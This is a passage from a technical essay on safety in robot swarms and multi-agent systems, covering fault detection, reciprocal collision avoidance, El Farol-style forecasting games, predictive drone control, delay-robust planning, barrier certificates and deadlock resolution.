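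The simulated robots also did not act on what they found. They could ignore a flagged neighbour when estimating the middle of the swarm, which would stop it from anchoring them, but at the current false-alarm rate they would ignore many healthy robots too. The detector also does not predict the anchoring. Healthy robots stuck around a broken one are following their program correctly, so they pass the check. Someone must already have worked out that a motionless robot that still transmits is dangerous.

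### What designers can list beforehand

Designers can do that part, as the table of 30 combinations showed. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of analysis into a six-stage process, from defining what has to be safe to testing the finished swarm where it will work. Its example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

The designers start from dangers to the whole system, such as a blocked passage, and write testable limits. Robots must stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest. At any time, fewer than 10% of them must be standing still (not having moved for more than ten seconds) outside the delivery area. If half the robots have motor faults, the number standing still must rise by less than 10%. Similar limits apply when a tenth of the swarm has complete radio failure.

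Designers should be able to use limits like these to detect anchoring before the robots leave the laboratory. They can switch off some motors in a simulation, leave the radios on and count how many robots stop. With a similar aim, *A Checklist for Safe Robot Swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions that engineers should answer before they deploy a swarm.

Designers can list the parts that may fail and what each failure does to the group, at least when the robots are identical and follow a few simple rules, but they cannot predict which robot will fail, when, or where it will be. Abeywickrama and colleagues ask for a log of the differences designers expect between testing and reality, which leaves out the differences nobody expects. A running robot has a better chance of detecting those, since Millard's detector needs only the healthy program and no list of faults. However, the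 detector misses mistakes in the program itself, because the simulated neighbour it uses for comparison makes the same mistakes.

Robots also need to be checked for gradual wear while they are running, because designers know that dirt clogs motors but not how clogged a particular motor is at any moment. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated robots that collect items and return them to a base while their motors and sensors slowly get worse. The robots compare about 50 seconds of one another's behaviour, including speed, turning and power use, and look for one that stands out. That robot then drives back to base for repair while it still can.

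O'Keeffe compared sending robots back early with the usual remedy of shutting a faulty robot down in place and sending out a replacement. A shut-down robot cannot anchor other robots, and this kind of failure looked harmless in the beacon swarm, but several shut-down robots can completely block a corridor 2 m wide. Sending robots back early worked at least as well in almost all the cases tested, although a robot that sets off too late still ends up stranded.

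## What happens when every agent predicts every other

Unlike a robot with a worn motor, a robot that makes its own forecasts might change course because a neighbour has predicted its path. Blum and colleagues ran their consequence engine on only one robot in the corridor. They warned that if two robots ran it, each engine would assume, roughly, that the other robot was going to carry on as before. The robots would then behave like two pedestrians who meet on a pavement and keep stepping aside and back at the same time. They would either never reach their goals or come too close to each other. Blum and colleagues expected random errors in the robots' movements to break the deadlock.

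Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, explains why two robots with the engine sometimes dodge towards each other. Normally one changes direction first and they pass easily. In one of five runs, both turned at the same moment because each had wrongly predicted that the other would keep its course. They got past after a brief dance. Five runs are too few to show how often this happens, but Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) describes later simulations in which the robots danced in 10% to 20% of trials. In one trial, each robot turned five times before they passed. The experimenters had not yet worked out what ended the dance.

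Each robot could be given a better model of the other, one that includes the other's engine, but that model would then need a model of the first robot, and so on. A robot that expects its neighbour to drive straight will swerve. A robot that expects its neighbour to swerve for this reason will drive straight, and one that expects its neighbour to reason that way and drive straight will swerve. If both robots stop after the same number of levels of prediction, both swerve or neither does, whatever that number is.

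### Half a swerve each

van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, found a way out that needs no recursion. They started from an older tool, the velocity obstacle. For robots A and B, this is the set of all velocities that would make A hit B at some point if B kept its present velocity. A robot that picks a velocity outside the set is safe, provided B does not change course.

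Suppose A and B are driving towards each other and need a relative sideways speed of 20 cm/s to miss. Each expects the other to go straight, so each swerves to its right at 20 cm/s. Their relative sideways speed is then 40 cm/s, twice what they need. At the next step, each sees the other swerving at 20 cm/s and concludes that it can safely go straight again. Both do, which puts them back on a collision course. This problem differs from the pedestrian dance, in which the two disagree about which side to pass on, because A and B always pick the same side.

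In the new method, each robot moves to the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the obstacle. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the current velocities and $VO(v_B)$ is the velocity obstacle, the velocities $v'$ that A must now avoid are

$$RVO=\{v' : 2v'-v_A\in VO(v_B)\}$$

In the example, each robot swerves at 10 cm/s, for a combined speed of exactly 20 cm/s. The old, straight course is still in the forbidden set, so neither robot goes back to it.

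van den Berg and colleagues prove that two robots following this rule will not collide if they pass on the same side. They also prove that the robots will choose the same side if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. Whether two robots collide depends only on the difference between their velocities. If the smallest change that saves A is $u$, the smallest that saves B is therefore $-u$, and for robots that are face to face this means that both go right or both go left. In an exactly head-on approach the two sides are equally close and the proof does not break the tie. Real robots rarely line up that precisely, though near the tie a small sensor error could still send them to different sides.

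In a simulated test, twelve discs stood in a circle and each had to cross to the opposite point. Their paths were chaotic with ordinary velocity obstacles, but with the new rule they were smooth and no discs collided. An ordinary computer of the time could work out more than ten rounds of decisions a second for 1,000 robots. Each robot needs to know its neighbours' positions, velocities and shapes, but the robots don't have to exchange messages. In a dense crowd, the forbidden velocities can include every velocity a robot can reach. The robot then chooses one by weighing the time until a collision against how far it would have to depart from its preferred velocity, and it is no longer guaranteed to avoid collisions.

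A later method from the same group, ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), keeps the equal split. It finds the smallest change $u$ in the robots' relative velocity that prevents a collision within a set time. If $n$ is the direction that leads out of danger, A must choose a velocity $v$ with

$$\left(v-\left(v_A+\tfrac{1}{2}u\right)\right)\cdot n\ \ge\ 0$$

A makes at least half of the change and relies on B for the rest. Each neighbour adds one such condition, and a computer can quickly find the best velocity that meets them all.

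Both methods assume that the other robot does its share. If B is a forklift whose driver is looking at a phone, A's swerve of 10 cm/s is half of what it needs. A makes up half of the remaining shortfall at each step, but the swerve it needs grows as the distance shrinks. The shares can be unequal, such as 30% and 70%, but if each robot believes that the other is doing 70%, together they make only 60% of the swerve. A robot must make the whole correction itself for things that don't react, such as a car in one of the simulations, so it has to know which of its neighbours are following the rule.

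### A forecast that everyone hears

Two robots can each make half of a correction, but a hundred robots deciding whether to enter the same place have no such natural split, since some should go and others should not. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) presents this problem as a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go without consulting one another, knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 people come.

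In a safety version, a loading platform can hold only 60 of a fleet's 100 robots. An operator forecasts how many will come and tells all of them. Every robot goes if the forecast is below 60 and stays away otherwise. No forecast can come true, because the only possible turnouts are 0 and 100, and forecasting either one produces the other. The operator will be wrong every time, even with unlimited computing power and knowledge of every robot's program.

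The trouble comes from the sudden jump at 60. Suppose some robots are more cautious than others, so that turnout falls gradually as the forecast rises. If the forecast is $F$ and turnout is $90-F/2$, the operator can look for a self-consistent forecast, one that still comes true after everyone has reacted to it:

$$F=90-\tfrac{1}{2}F \quad\Rightarrow\quad F=60$$

If turnout changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast is self-consistent. On a graph of turnout against forecast, with both running from 0 to 100, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right has to meet the diagonal, where turnout equals the forecast.

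Trial and error doesn't always find that forecast. If the operator starts at 40 and always announces the previous turnout, the forecasts are 40, 70, 55 and 62.5, and the error halves each time. If the robots react more strongly, so that turnout is $150-1.5F$, the self-consistent forecast is still 60. But an operator who starts at 58 then announces 63, 55.5 and about 67, moving further from 60 each week.

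A self-consistent forecast may also be unsafe. If each robot goes with probability 0.6, independently of the others, a forecast of 60 is right on average. But turnout typically varies by about five either way, so the platform is overloaded almost half the time. To make overloads rare, the robots have to aim for an average turnout below 60.

| Chance that each robot goes | Average turnout | Chance of more than 60 | Average number of unused places |
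|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 | 46% | 2 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 13% | 5 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 1.8% | 10 |
| 0.48 | 48 | 0.6% | 12 |

By Arthur's stricter standard, under which 60 is already too many, the first and last figures become 54% and 1.1%. At 0.48, the fleet gains safety but leaves a fifth of the platform empty. With 10,000 robots and room for 6,000, a similar level of safety leaves only about 2% of the places empty, because random differences between robots largely cancel out in a larger fleet. A list naming the 60 robots that may come would leave no places empty, but someone would have to draw it up and send it out.

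Aiming low is also hard to sustain among robots with different owners. If every other robot goes with probability 0.48, a robot that always goes will nearly always find room. Every owner can work this out, and the spare room disappears as more of them set their robots to always go.

Arthur wanted to know what people would do without an operator or an agreed probability. In his simulations, each of the 100 agents had a few simple rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago". Each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and 60% predicted fewer, although agents kept changing which rule they followed. Arthur reasoned that if 70% of the rules predicted more than 60 for a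 while, only 30 people would come, and more agents would then switch to rules that predicted about 30. He admitted that this looked difficult to prove exactly.

An average of 60 is a good result for a bar, but on the platform it would mean overloads in many weeks. The balance also depends on the agents having varied rules. Arthur points out that if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 agents would turn up every time.

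### When agents share their rules

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the bar problem into the minority game, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*. An odd number of agents each pick one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible run of recent results. Each agent has a few strategies and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

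With a memory of $m$ rounds there are $2^m$ possible runs of results and $2^{2^m}$ tables. A memory of two rounds gives 16 tables, so if 101 agents hold two each, about a dozen agents hold each table. When one table does well, the agents who hold it start using it and crowd onto the same side. The game's main result is that with short memories, the numbers on each side swing more widely than if everyone tossed a coin. With longer memories there are many more tables and agents share them less, so the swings can become smaller than with coin tosses.

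Suppose the 100 robots at the loading platform decide in 20 groups of five, as might happen if the robots in each group run the same program. Each group goes together with probability 0.48. Average turnout is still 48, but the spread grows by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, and the chance of an overload rises from 0.6% to almost 10%. A designer who tested robots only one at a time would miss this difference, because each robot still goes with probability 0.48.

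### Can perfectly rational agents predict one another?

Arthur's agents used crude rules of thumb. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, asked whether ideal reasoners would do better. In their example, A and B each lay down a penny every day, showing heads or tails. If the coins match, B buys A a treat, and if they differ, A buys B one. The treat, perhaps an ice cream or a bag of chips, depends on which sides the coins show, and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

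Suppose A and B each choose heads or tails, with A trying to match B and B trying to differ from A. A notices that B has been alternating, expects tails, and plays tails. If B predicts this, B plays heads, and A's prediction is wrong. As long as both players choose a definite side, at least one of them has mispredicted. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other knows the odds.

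A strictly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same. Say B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. If $u$ is how much B values an outcome, B randomises only if

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone})+0.873\,u(\text{eat chips})=0.127\,u(\text{drink coke})+0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

Foster and Young let the players' tastes vary over a continuous range, so the chance that the two sides are exactly equal is zero. B's forecast cannot make them equal either, because it depends on B's initial beliefs and the past coins, and only finitely many sequences of coins are possible by any given day. So B almost never randomises, and neither does A, which means that at least one of them is always predicting badly.

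This simple version assumes that the players care only about the current period. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, and it holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn. They count a player as having learned to predict if the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero. They prove that in some games at least one player never learns to predict. In a draft they wrote that someone makes a bad prediction in almost every period, but the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* makes the weaker claim that predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

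The result assumes that players always choose the best response to their forecasts, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that tosses a coin between two nearly equal options. It also assumes that each player knows the range of tastes the other might have but not the actual ones, and learns only by watching what the other does. The penny example also depends on opposed interests. Two robots in a corridor both gain when each can predict the other, and once both keep right, neither has a reason to switch sides. The theorem is more worrying for agents that compete, such as delivery robots from rival firms trying to reach the same lift first.

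Even in the penny game, an outsider may be able to predict the averages. If each player responds to how often the other has played heads so far, the shares of heads and tails stabilize in the long run, although neither player learns to predict the next coin. That could be enough for an engineer who needs to know how often a platform will overload, but not on which days.

### Beliefs that include the other players

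Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players learn to predict one another if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player of the penny game believes that the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. Each then picks whichever side looks better instead of tossing a coin, so both started with beliefs that gave no probability to the other's real strategy.

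Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein answered this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), using an imaginary device from *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Two programs, A and B, cannot predict each other by simulation, because A would have to run B, which would have to run A, and so on forever. A reflective oracle avoids this loop by answering questions of the form "is this program more than 50% likely to output 1?", even when the program can consult the oracle too. If the probability is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random.

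A program can ask the oracle whether it will output 1 and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. An oracle that always answers yes is wrong because the program then always outputs 0, and one that always answers no is wrong because the program then always outputs 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is the case in which random answers are allowed. The platform forecast failed because turnout jumped from 100 to 0, whereas random answers let the program's probability of outputting 1 take values between 0 and 1.

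*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that initially gives some probability to every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute. Such a program can also compute the agent's best strategy. Environments that contain other agents of the same kind are therefore included, so each agent gives the others some probability from the start.

The solution is compatible with Foster and Young's theorem because programs can describe only a countable list of agents, and tastes drawn from a continuous range will almost always fall outside any such list. The solution is limited in practice because no ordinary program can compute the oracle. A program can produce guesses that approach the oracle's answers, but there is no general way to tell how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*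 (2025) extends this kind of approximation from programs with two possible outputs to programs with more. The theory then covers more games, but it still does not give a robot an answer within half a second.

### Conventions

Robots that have to decide quickly can manage without predicting each other if they share a convention, such as keeping right. If their conventions differ, they can fail to coordinate. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, language models trained on American and Indian rules drove two cars on a two-lane road as an ambulance came up behind them. A separate model with vision described the scene in words, and each driving model replied with a single move, such as changing to the right lane or holding its speed. The models could not talk beforehand or learn from earlier attempts. In most runs, their moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

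Hammond and colleagues caution that the test was simple and its results may not apply to real cars with complex sensors and continuous steering. Better prediction also might not have helped. If each model had known the other's training and adapted to it, the American-trained car would have moved left and the Indian-trained one right, and they would have blocked the road again. They needed a rule about who adapts to whom, for instance that everyone follows the law of the country they are in.

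When agents have time to communicate, Hammond and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which one agent announces what it will do and the rest adapt. If all the agents want the same outcome, the leader has no reason to lie and the others have no reason not to follow. Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, except where agents must decide in a split second or sending messages takes too many resources.

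In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave Arthur's puzzle to language-model agents that could talk to each other, but talking did not keep attendance below the limit. They placed 20 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a 50-by-50 grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents (60%) were inside. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square, send a message to others nearby and write itself a short memory. The agents inside learned whether the bar was comfortable, but no agent learned how many were there.

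In all ten runs, the number of agents in the bar tended to settle slightly above the limit. But agents inside chose to stay less often when the bar was crowded (42.4% of the time) than when it was comfortable (76.5%). Those who had been inside longest were the most likely to stay. One agent repeatedly left to make room for others, although nobody had told it to.

The experiment is a poor test of forecasting, because the agents were not prompted to avoid crowds or predict attendance. But they invited one another along and gathered in groups before the bar filled up, which is a way of overshooting that Arthur's model did not include. Late in one run they began adding hashtags such as "#positivity" to their messages. Across the runs, fewer agents left the bar around the time the first hashtag appeared, and Takata and colleagues conclude that the hashtags helped keep them there. But departures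 began to fall several steps before the first hashtag, so the agents may already have decided to stay.

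## Drones and ground robots that must avoid each other

Drones flying through the same trees have no time for conversations like those in the simulated bar, but they can exchange numbers. Engineers mainly use two methods to prevent collisions in such a group. In predictive control, each drone plans a few seconds of flight around its neighbours' expected paths, carries out the first step and plans again. With a safety barrier certificate, a robot needs only the present distance and speed of each neighbour, and a formula limits how fast the two may approach each other.

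### Planning a few seconds ahead

Soria, Schiano and Floreano (2021), in *Predictive Control of Aerial Swarms in Cluttered Environments*, compared predictive control with a reactive method on five small drones crossing a 10 m square full of pillars. The reactive method, called a potential field, steers each drone with imaginary forces. Neighbours attract it when they are too far away and repel it when they are too close, obstacles repel it, and a steady pull leads it across. This takes very little computing, but obstacles also slow the drones down. If the designers weaken the repulsion to prevent that, some drones may collide.

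The predictive controller gives each possible plan a cost and looks for the cheapest. In simple form, drone $i$ adds this much at each future step:

$$w_1\sum_{j}\left(d_{ij}^2-d^2\right)^2+w_2\left(v_i^2-v^2\right)^2+w_3\sin^4\theta_i+w_4a_i^2$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance to neighbour $j$ and $d$ the preferred distance (0.8 m), $v_i$ is the drone's speed and $v$ the preferred speed (0.5 m/s), $\theta_i$ is the angle between its course and the preferred direction, and $a_i$ is its acceleration. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set how much each departure matters. The controller adds up the costs of all the drones over all the steps to the prediction horizon. The cheapest plan must also meet these constraints at every step:

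$$d_{ij}\ge d_{\text{safe}},\qquad d_{im}\ge o_{\text{safe}},\qquad |v_i|\le v_{\max},\qquad |a_i|\le a_{\max}$$

where $d_{im}$ is the distance to obstacle $m$. A plan may depart from the preferred spacing at a price, but it may not break the safety distances or ask for more than the motors can do. The corridor robot had half a second to try out a few ready-made actions, whereas this controller adjusts the whole path bit by bit until the cost stops falling.

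In simulation, Soria and colleagues ran each method ten times at each of three obstacle densities. "Order" in the table measures how well the drones' directions agree, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Obstacles per m² | Time to cross, reactive | Time to cross, predictive | Order, reactive | Order, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 21.6 s | 20.5 s | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.12 | 25.4 s | 20.5 s | 0.92 | 0.98 |
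| 0.20 | 27.5 s | 20.7 s | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Flying ten metres at 0.5 m/s takes 20 seconds, so the predictive swarm hardly slowed down. It had no collisions, while a few drones using the reactive method hit obstacles at the two higher densities.

The comparison probably slightly overstates predictive control's speed advantage. The reactive method has many parameters, and the researchers set them with an automatic search that rewarded orderly flight and few collisions but not speed. They also report that the predictive swarm was 57% faster in one layout, a bigger gap than in any of the averages above. In that layout neither swarm hit anything, but the predictive drones passed within 3 cm of an obstacle, while the reactive ones kept at least 14 cm away. The predictive method doesn't penalize a plan for passing close to an obstacle as long as it respects the safety distance, so whoever sets that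 distance has to allow for errors. For flights with five real palm-sized drones, the researchers left a margin of 25 cm around the pillars. None of the drones collided, though they kept less exactly to their target speed than the simulated ones.

### One computer or many

In the experiments, a single computer on the ground solved one joint problem for all five drones and radioed the commands to them. It needed almost a tenth of a second for each round, even after the researchers cut the number of improvement steps, and the problem grows with every drone added. EPFL's news release about this work, *Helping drone swarms avoid obstacles without hitting each other*, quotes Soria as saying that "drones are commanded using local information and can modify their trajectories autonomously", but the information was local only in the sense that each drone's objective depended on its nearest neighbours.

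A distributed version followed the same year in *Distributed Predictive Drone Swarms in Cluttered Environments* (Soria, Schiano and Floreano, 2021). Each drone solves its own, smaller problem. Every 0.2 seconds it plans the next 3 seconds of its flight and shares the plan with its neighbours. It tries to stay at least 30 cm from their planned paths for the next 1.8 seconds, which is how long a drone at full speed needs to brake to a stop. Plans that come closer are penalized but allowed, because otherwise a drone in a crowd might find no plan at all.

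The researchers simulated between 4 and 36 drones. Solving one drone's problem took an average of 9 milliseconds in the smallest swarm and 16 in the largest. With position errors of a few centimetres, the closest approach between drones fell from 30 cm with 4 drones to 23 cm with 36. Two drones touch when their centres are 14 cm apart. A variant that needed less computation checked each plan only at the moment of its first predicted collision. It finished missions about 20% sooner, but its closest approaches were between 10 and 18 cm, and some drones collided.

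Even the more careful version failed when position errors were larger. Drones began to hit obstacles when the errors had a standard deviation of 4 cm, and to hit each other at 5.6 cm. A motion-capture system can easily measure positions more accurately than that, but a camera on a drone might not.

Soria and colleagues then flew 8 and 16 real drones without a collision, although two drones in the larger swarm came within 20 cm of each other. The planning was distributed, but a ground station solved every drone's problem in parallel and passed the plans between its own processes instead of sending them by radio from drone to drone. The flights therefore did not test what happens when drones depend on radio links for one another's plans. Others have since applied the method to tiny robots that move by vibrating, in *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots*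 (2026).

### Sharing a plan instead of guessing it

Sharing plans can save a great deal of computing. If each of $N$ drones simulates all $N$, the group runs $N^2$ simulations, which for 36 drones is 1,296. If each drone simulates only itself and broadcasts its path, the group runs 36. Together the drones then carry out a single simulation of the whole swarm, spread over many processors. (A drone that guesses the paths of only its five nearest neighbours also avoids the full $N^2$, but it still does six simulations instead of one.)

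Broadcasting plans also means that a drone doesn't need to know its neighbours' response functions. It doesn't have to predict how a neighbour will react to a pillar, because the neighbour has already worked that out using its own destination and battery level. But each drone depends on the others to send their plans and follow them. Birds don't broadcast their plans, and a rival firm's drones may not either.

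Even when drones share their plans, each must still allow for the others predicting too. Each drone treats the plans it has received as fixed while it makes its own. If two drones replan at the same moment, each around the other's old path, both may choose the same gap between two trees. Two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction have the same problem, but the drones discover the conflict from each other's next messages, if those arrive soon enough.

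### When the plan arrives late

A message delay is dangerous only when the sender has changed its plan and the news hasn't arrived yet. Suppose messages take 100 milliseconds. At time 0, drone A checks a new path against B's latest known plan and switches to it. At 60 milliseconds, B checks a new path against A's old one and switches too. When A's message arrives at 100 milliseconds, the drones are already flying on paths that cross, even though each made its check correctly with the information it had.

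Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, deal with this by making each drone wait. MADER is an earlier planner from the same group at MIT, in which drones plan whenever they like and assume that messages arrive at once. In the new version a drone goes through these steps:

1. It works out a new path that avoids every plan it has received.
2. It checks the path against any messages that came in while it was computing.
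3. It broadcasts the path as a candidate and continues on its old path, which it already knows to be clear.
4. For a fixed waiting time, it goes on checking the candidate against incoming messages. If it finds a conflict, it drops the candidate and starts again.
5. If it finds none, it switches to the new path and announces that it has done so.

Until the announcement, the other drones have to stay clear of both its old path and its candidate.

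Now the same two drones each wait 125 milliseconds after broadcasting a candidate. A broadcasts its candidate at time 0 and B broadcasts a conflicting one at 60. A's message reaches B at 100, before B's wait ends at 185, so B drops its candidate. B's message reaches A only at 160, after A has switched, but this is safe because B has already dropped its candidate. The proof extends this reasoning to every order in which two drones can send and receive. If no message takes longer than the waiting time, the drone that broadcasts last always hears of the other's candidate before its own wait ends. If the two broadcast almost together, both may hear in time and drop their candidates, which is safe but wastes a round.

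Kondo and colleagues simulated ten drones swapping places across a circle, 100 times for each of five delays. The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision.

| Added delay | 0 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MADER | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| EDG-Team | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| MADER | 95 | 92 | 87 | 72 | 70 |
| EGO-Swarm | 34 | 27 | 27 | 48 | 29 |

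MADER had some collisions even with no added delay, because real computers never deliver messages instantly. EDG-Team did nearly as well as Robust MADER, but in dense situations it relies on one central planner. EGO-Swarm's results barely change with the delay, so most of its failures must have another cause.

Waiting makes the drones arrive later. In a separate test with ten moving obstacles and a 50-millisecond delay, drones took 15.8 seconds on average to arrive with Robust MADER and 10.5 seconds with MADER. MADER avoided collisions in 99 of 100 runs of that test, so the extra five seconds improved safety only slightly. The ten drones swapping places also got permanently stuck in 1% of runs at the two shortest delays.

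In the real flights, the drones planned on board. The researchers counted seven potential collisions in five one-minute flights of six drones using MADER, and none in five with Robust MADER. When the drones sent messages directly to one another, the average delay was 50 milliseconds, but the longest was 483. The researchers had set the waiting time to 50 milliseconds, so about a quarter of the messages took longer than the proof allows. No drones collided, which is encouraging but not a guarantee, especially with only 22 flights in all. A wait long enough to cover the slowest message would have been almost ten times as long, and a drone at the top speed of 5.8 m/s travels 2.8 m in that time. A lost message amounts to an infinite delay, and Kondo and colleagues say their method does not handle lost messages.

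### A braking rule in place of a forecast

The safety barrier certificate of Wang and colleagues needs no exchange of plans and no long forecast. Let $d$ be the distance between robots $i$ and $j$, $D_s$ the smallest distance they must keep, and $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ the hardest braking each can manage. The pair is safe as long as

$$\text{closing speed}\le\sqrt{2(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)(d-D_s)}$$

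Suppose both robots can brake at 1 m/s² and are 2 m farther apart than the safety distance. Their combined braking is 2 m/s², so they can stop within those 2 m if they approach each other at no more than $\sqrt{2\times2\times2}\approx2.8$ m/s. If they have only half a metre, the limit is 1.4 m/s.

The formula includes a forecast of only one future, in which both robots brake as hard as they can. The researchers worked out that future in advance for every possible speed and distance, so the robot only has to plug in its current values. It can also ignore robots that are far away. With a typical setting, two robots with this braking ability and a top speed of 1 m/s can ignore each other until the gap between them is about 3.2 m more than the safety distance.

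To see why a pair that starts safe stays safe, let $h$ be the allowed closing speed minus the actual one. The pair is safe while $h$ is zero or more. The certificate permits only commands for which

$$\dot h\ge-\gamma h^3$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. With $\gamma=1$, a pair with $h=1$ may lose its margin at a rate of 1 per second, and a pair with $h=0.1$ at a rate of only 0.001. At $h=0$ the margin may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative. Among the permitted commands, the robot takes the one closest to what its ordinary controller wanted.

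The robots can divide the work of avoiding each other, as in ORCA, but in proportion to their braking ability rather than equally. In a test with three small robots that could brake at 2 m/s² and a large one that could brake at only 0.5 m/s², the small ones turned aside while the large one kept going. Wang and colleagues prove that the robots can use different values of $\gamma$. A robot with a large $\gamma$ drives boldly and one with a small $\gamma$ gives way early, so a designer can give an ambulance priority by assigning it a large $\gamma$. The robots also don't need to know each other's exact braking ability, as long as they never overestimate it. A robot can start with the lowest possible estimate and raise it when it sees a neighbour brake harder.

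The robots do have to rely on each other to brake. If one of the two robots in the example keeps its speed, the other needs 4 m to match its velocity, and they are still closing at 2 m/s when the 2 m run out. To be safe next to something that may not react, a robot has to count only its own braking, which lowers the limit on closing speed from 2.8 to 2 m/s. The guarantee also requires at least one permitted command. In a crowd, the conditions for several neighbours may contradict one another, and Wang and colleagues concede that the controller then has no solution.

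Robots can count on each other in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech where people upload programs over the internet to run on a swarm of small robots. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes a system meant to protect the hardware even from malicious users. These robots take speed commands and stop almost at once, so a simpler condition without braking distances is enough. By default, the server passes every command through the certificate, a filter that runs more than 30 times a second. Because the same filter governs all the robots, it doesn't matter how badly the uploaded program behaves. Users can switch the filter off if their program does little damage in 50 simulated runs with random errors.

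### Robots that never collide and never arrive

Suppose the two robots meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for passing. Each is meant to go forward, and the certificate lets them approach more and more slowly until they stop at the safety distance. The permitted command closest to "go forward" is then "stay where you are". Nothing changes after that, so both robots stay there permanently. The blockage is an emergent hazard even though neither robot ever violates the safety condition. Wang and colleagues mention the problem in their conclusion but leave it open.

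Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, describe such a deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the pull towards each robot's goal exactly cancels the push from the safety condition. They prove that these states always exist and lie on the boundary of the safe set, where robots are as close together as the safety condition allows. The difficulty of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. They also give a procedure for robots to escape deadlock without central control, which they tested in simulation with two and three robots and on real robots. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) identifies settings, starting positions and goals that always lead to deadlock, so a designer can rule some of them out beforehand.

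More recent methods are designed to detect deadlock early or rule it out. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator of when a robot needs to start resolving a deadlock, and uses a single controller to resolve deadlocks, avoid collisions and reach the goal.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) presents a controller for robots on fixed corridors that cross. Only one robot may be in the crossing zone at a time, and the zone grows with the robots' speeds to leave room for stopping. A table of numbers sets which robot in each pair should tend to give way. These numbers are part of the objective function that the controller minimises, so they influence the crossing order but don't fix it.

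The robots provably cannot all get stuck. Suppose they have all stopped before the crossing. At zero speed the safety condition does not restrict acceleration, every robot's ordinary controller tells it to move, and the table ranks one robot above all the others. The optimal command then makes at least one robot accelerate, so they cannot all stay stopped.

In simulation, two robots started 30 m from the crossing, and the one that the table favoured went first. When the favoured robot broke down 10 m short of the centre, the other went ahead of it. When it broke down inside the zone, the other stopped at the edge, where it would presumably wait as long as the wreck stayed. The design therefore prevents deadlock between working robots, but a broken-down robot can still block the crossing. The design also relies on one central computer that knows the state of every robot, and the simulations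 included only two robots. Its definition of deadlock covers only the time before the first robot gets through, so in a larger group the remaining robots would need their own ranking.

### What designers can prove for any number of robots

Ten flying robots may keep their formation and lose it when an eleventh joins, so a designer would like a proof that covers every size of swarm. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) starts from a result that Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen published in 1986. They showed that the general problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine, for every design and property, whether the property holds at all sizes. This is because someone could design a group in which $n$ members carry out the first $n$ steps of a computer program and raise an alarm if the program has finished. The alarm stays silent for every $n$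 only if the program runs for ever, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine that for all programs.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio found a class of swarms for which an algorithm does exist. The robots are identical, move in step on a finite grid and have a finite number of internal states. Each responds to which actions its neighbours take, but not to how many neighbours take them. This last restriction matters most because once a swarm is large enough to produce every combination of actions that can make a difference, adding robots produces no new ones.

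The procedure first computes a number $t$ such that the property holds either for all swarms of $t$ or more robots or for none of them. An ordinary model checker, a program that goes through every possible run, then tests a swarm of exactly $t$ robots, and the result applies to all larger swarms. Smaller swarms may behave differently and need their own checks.

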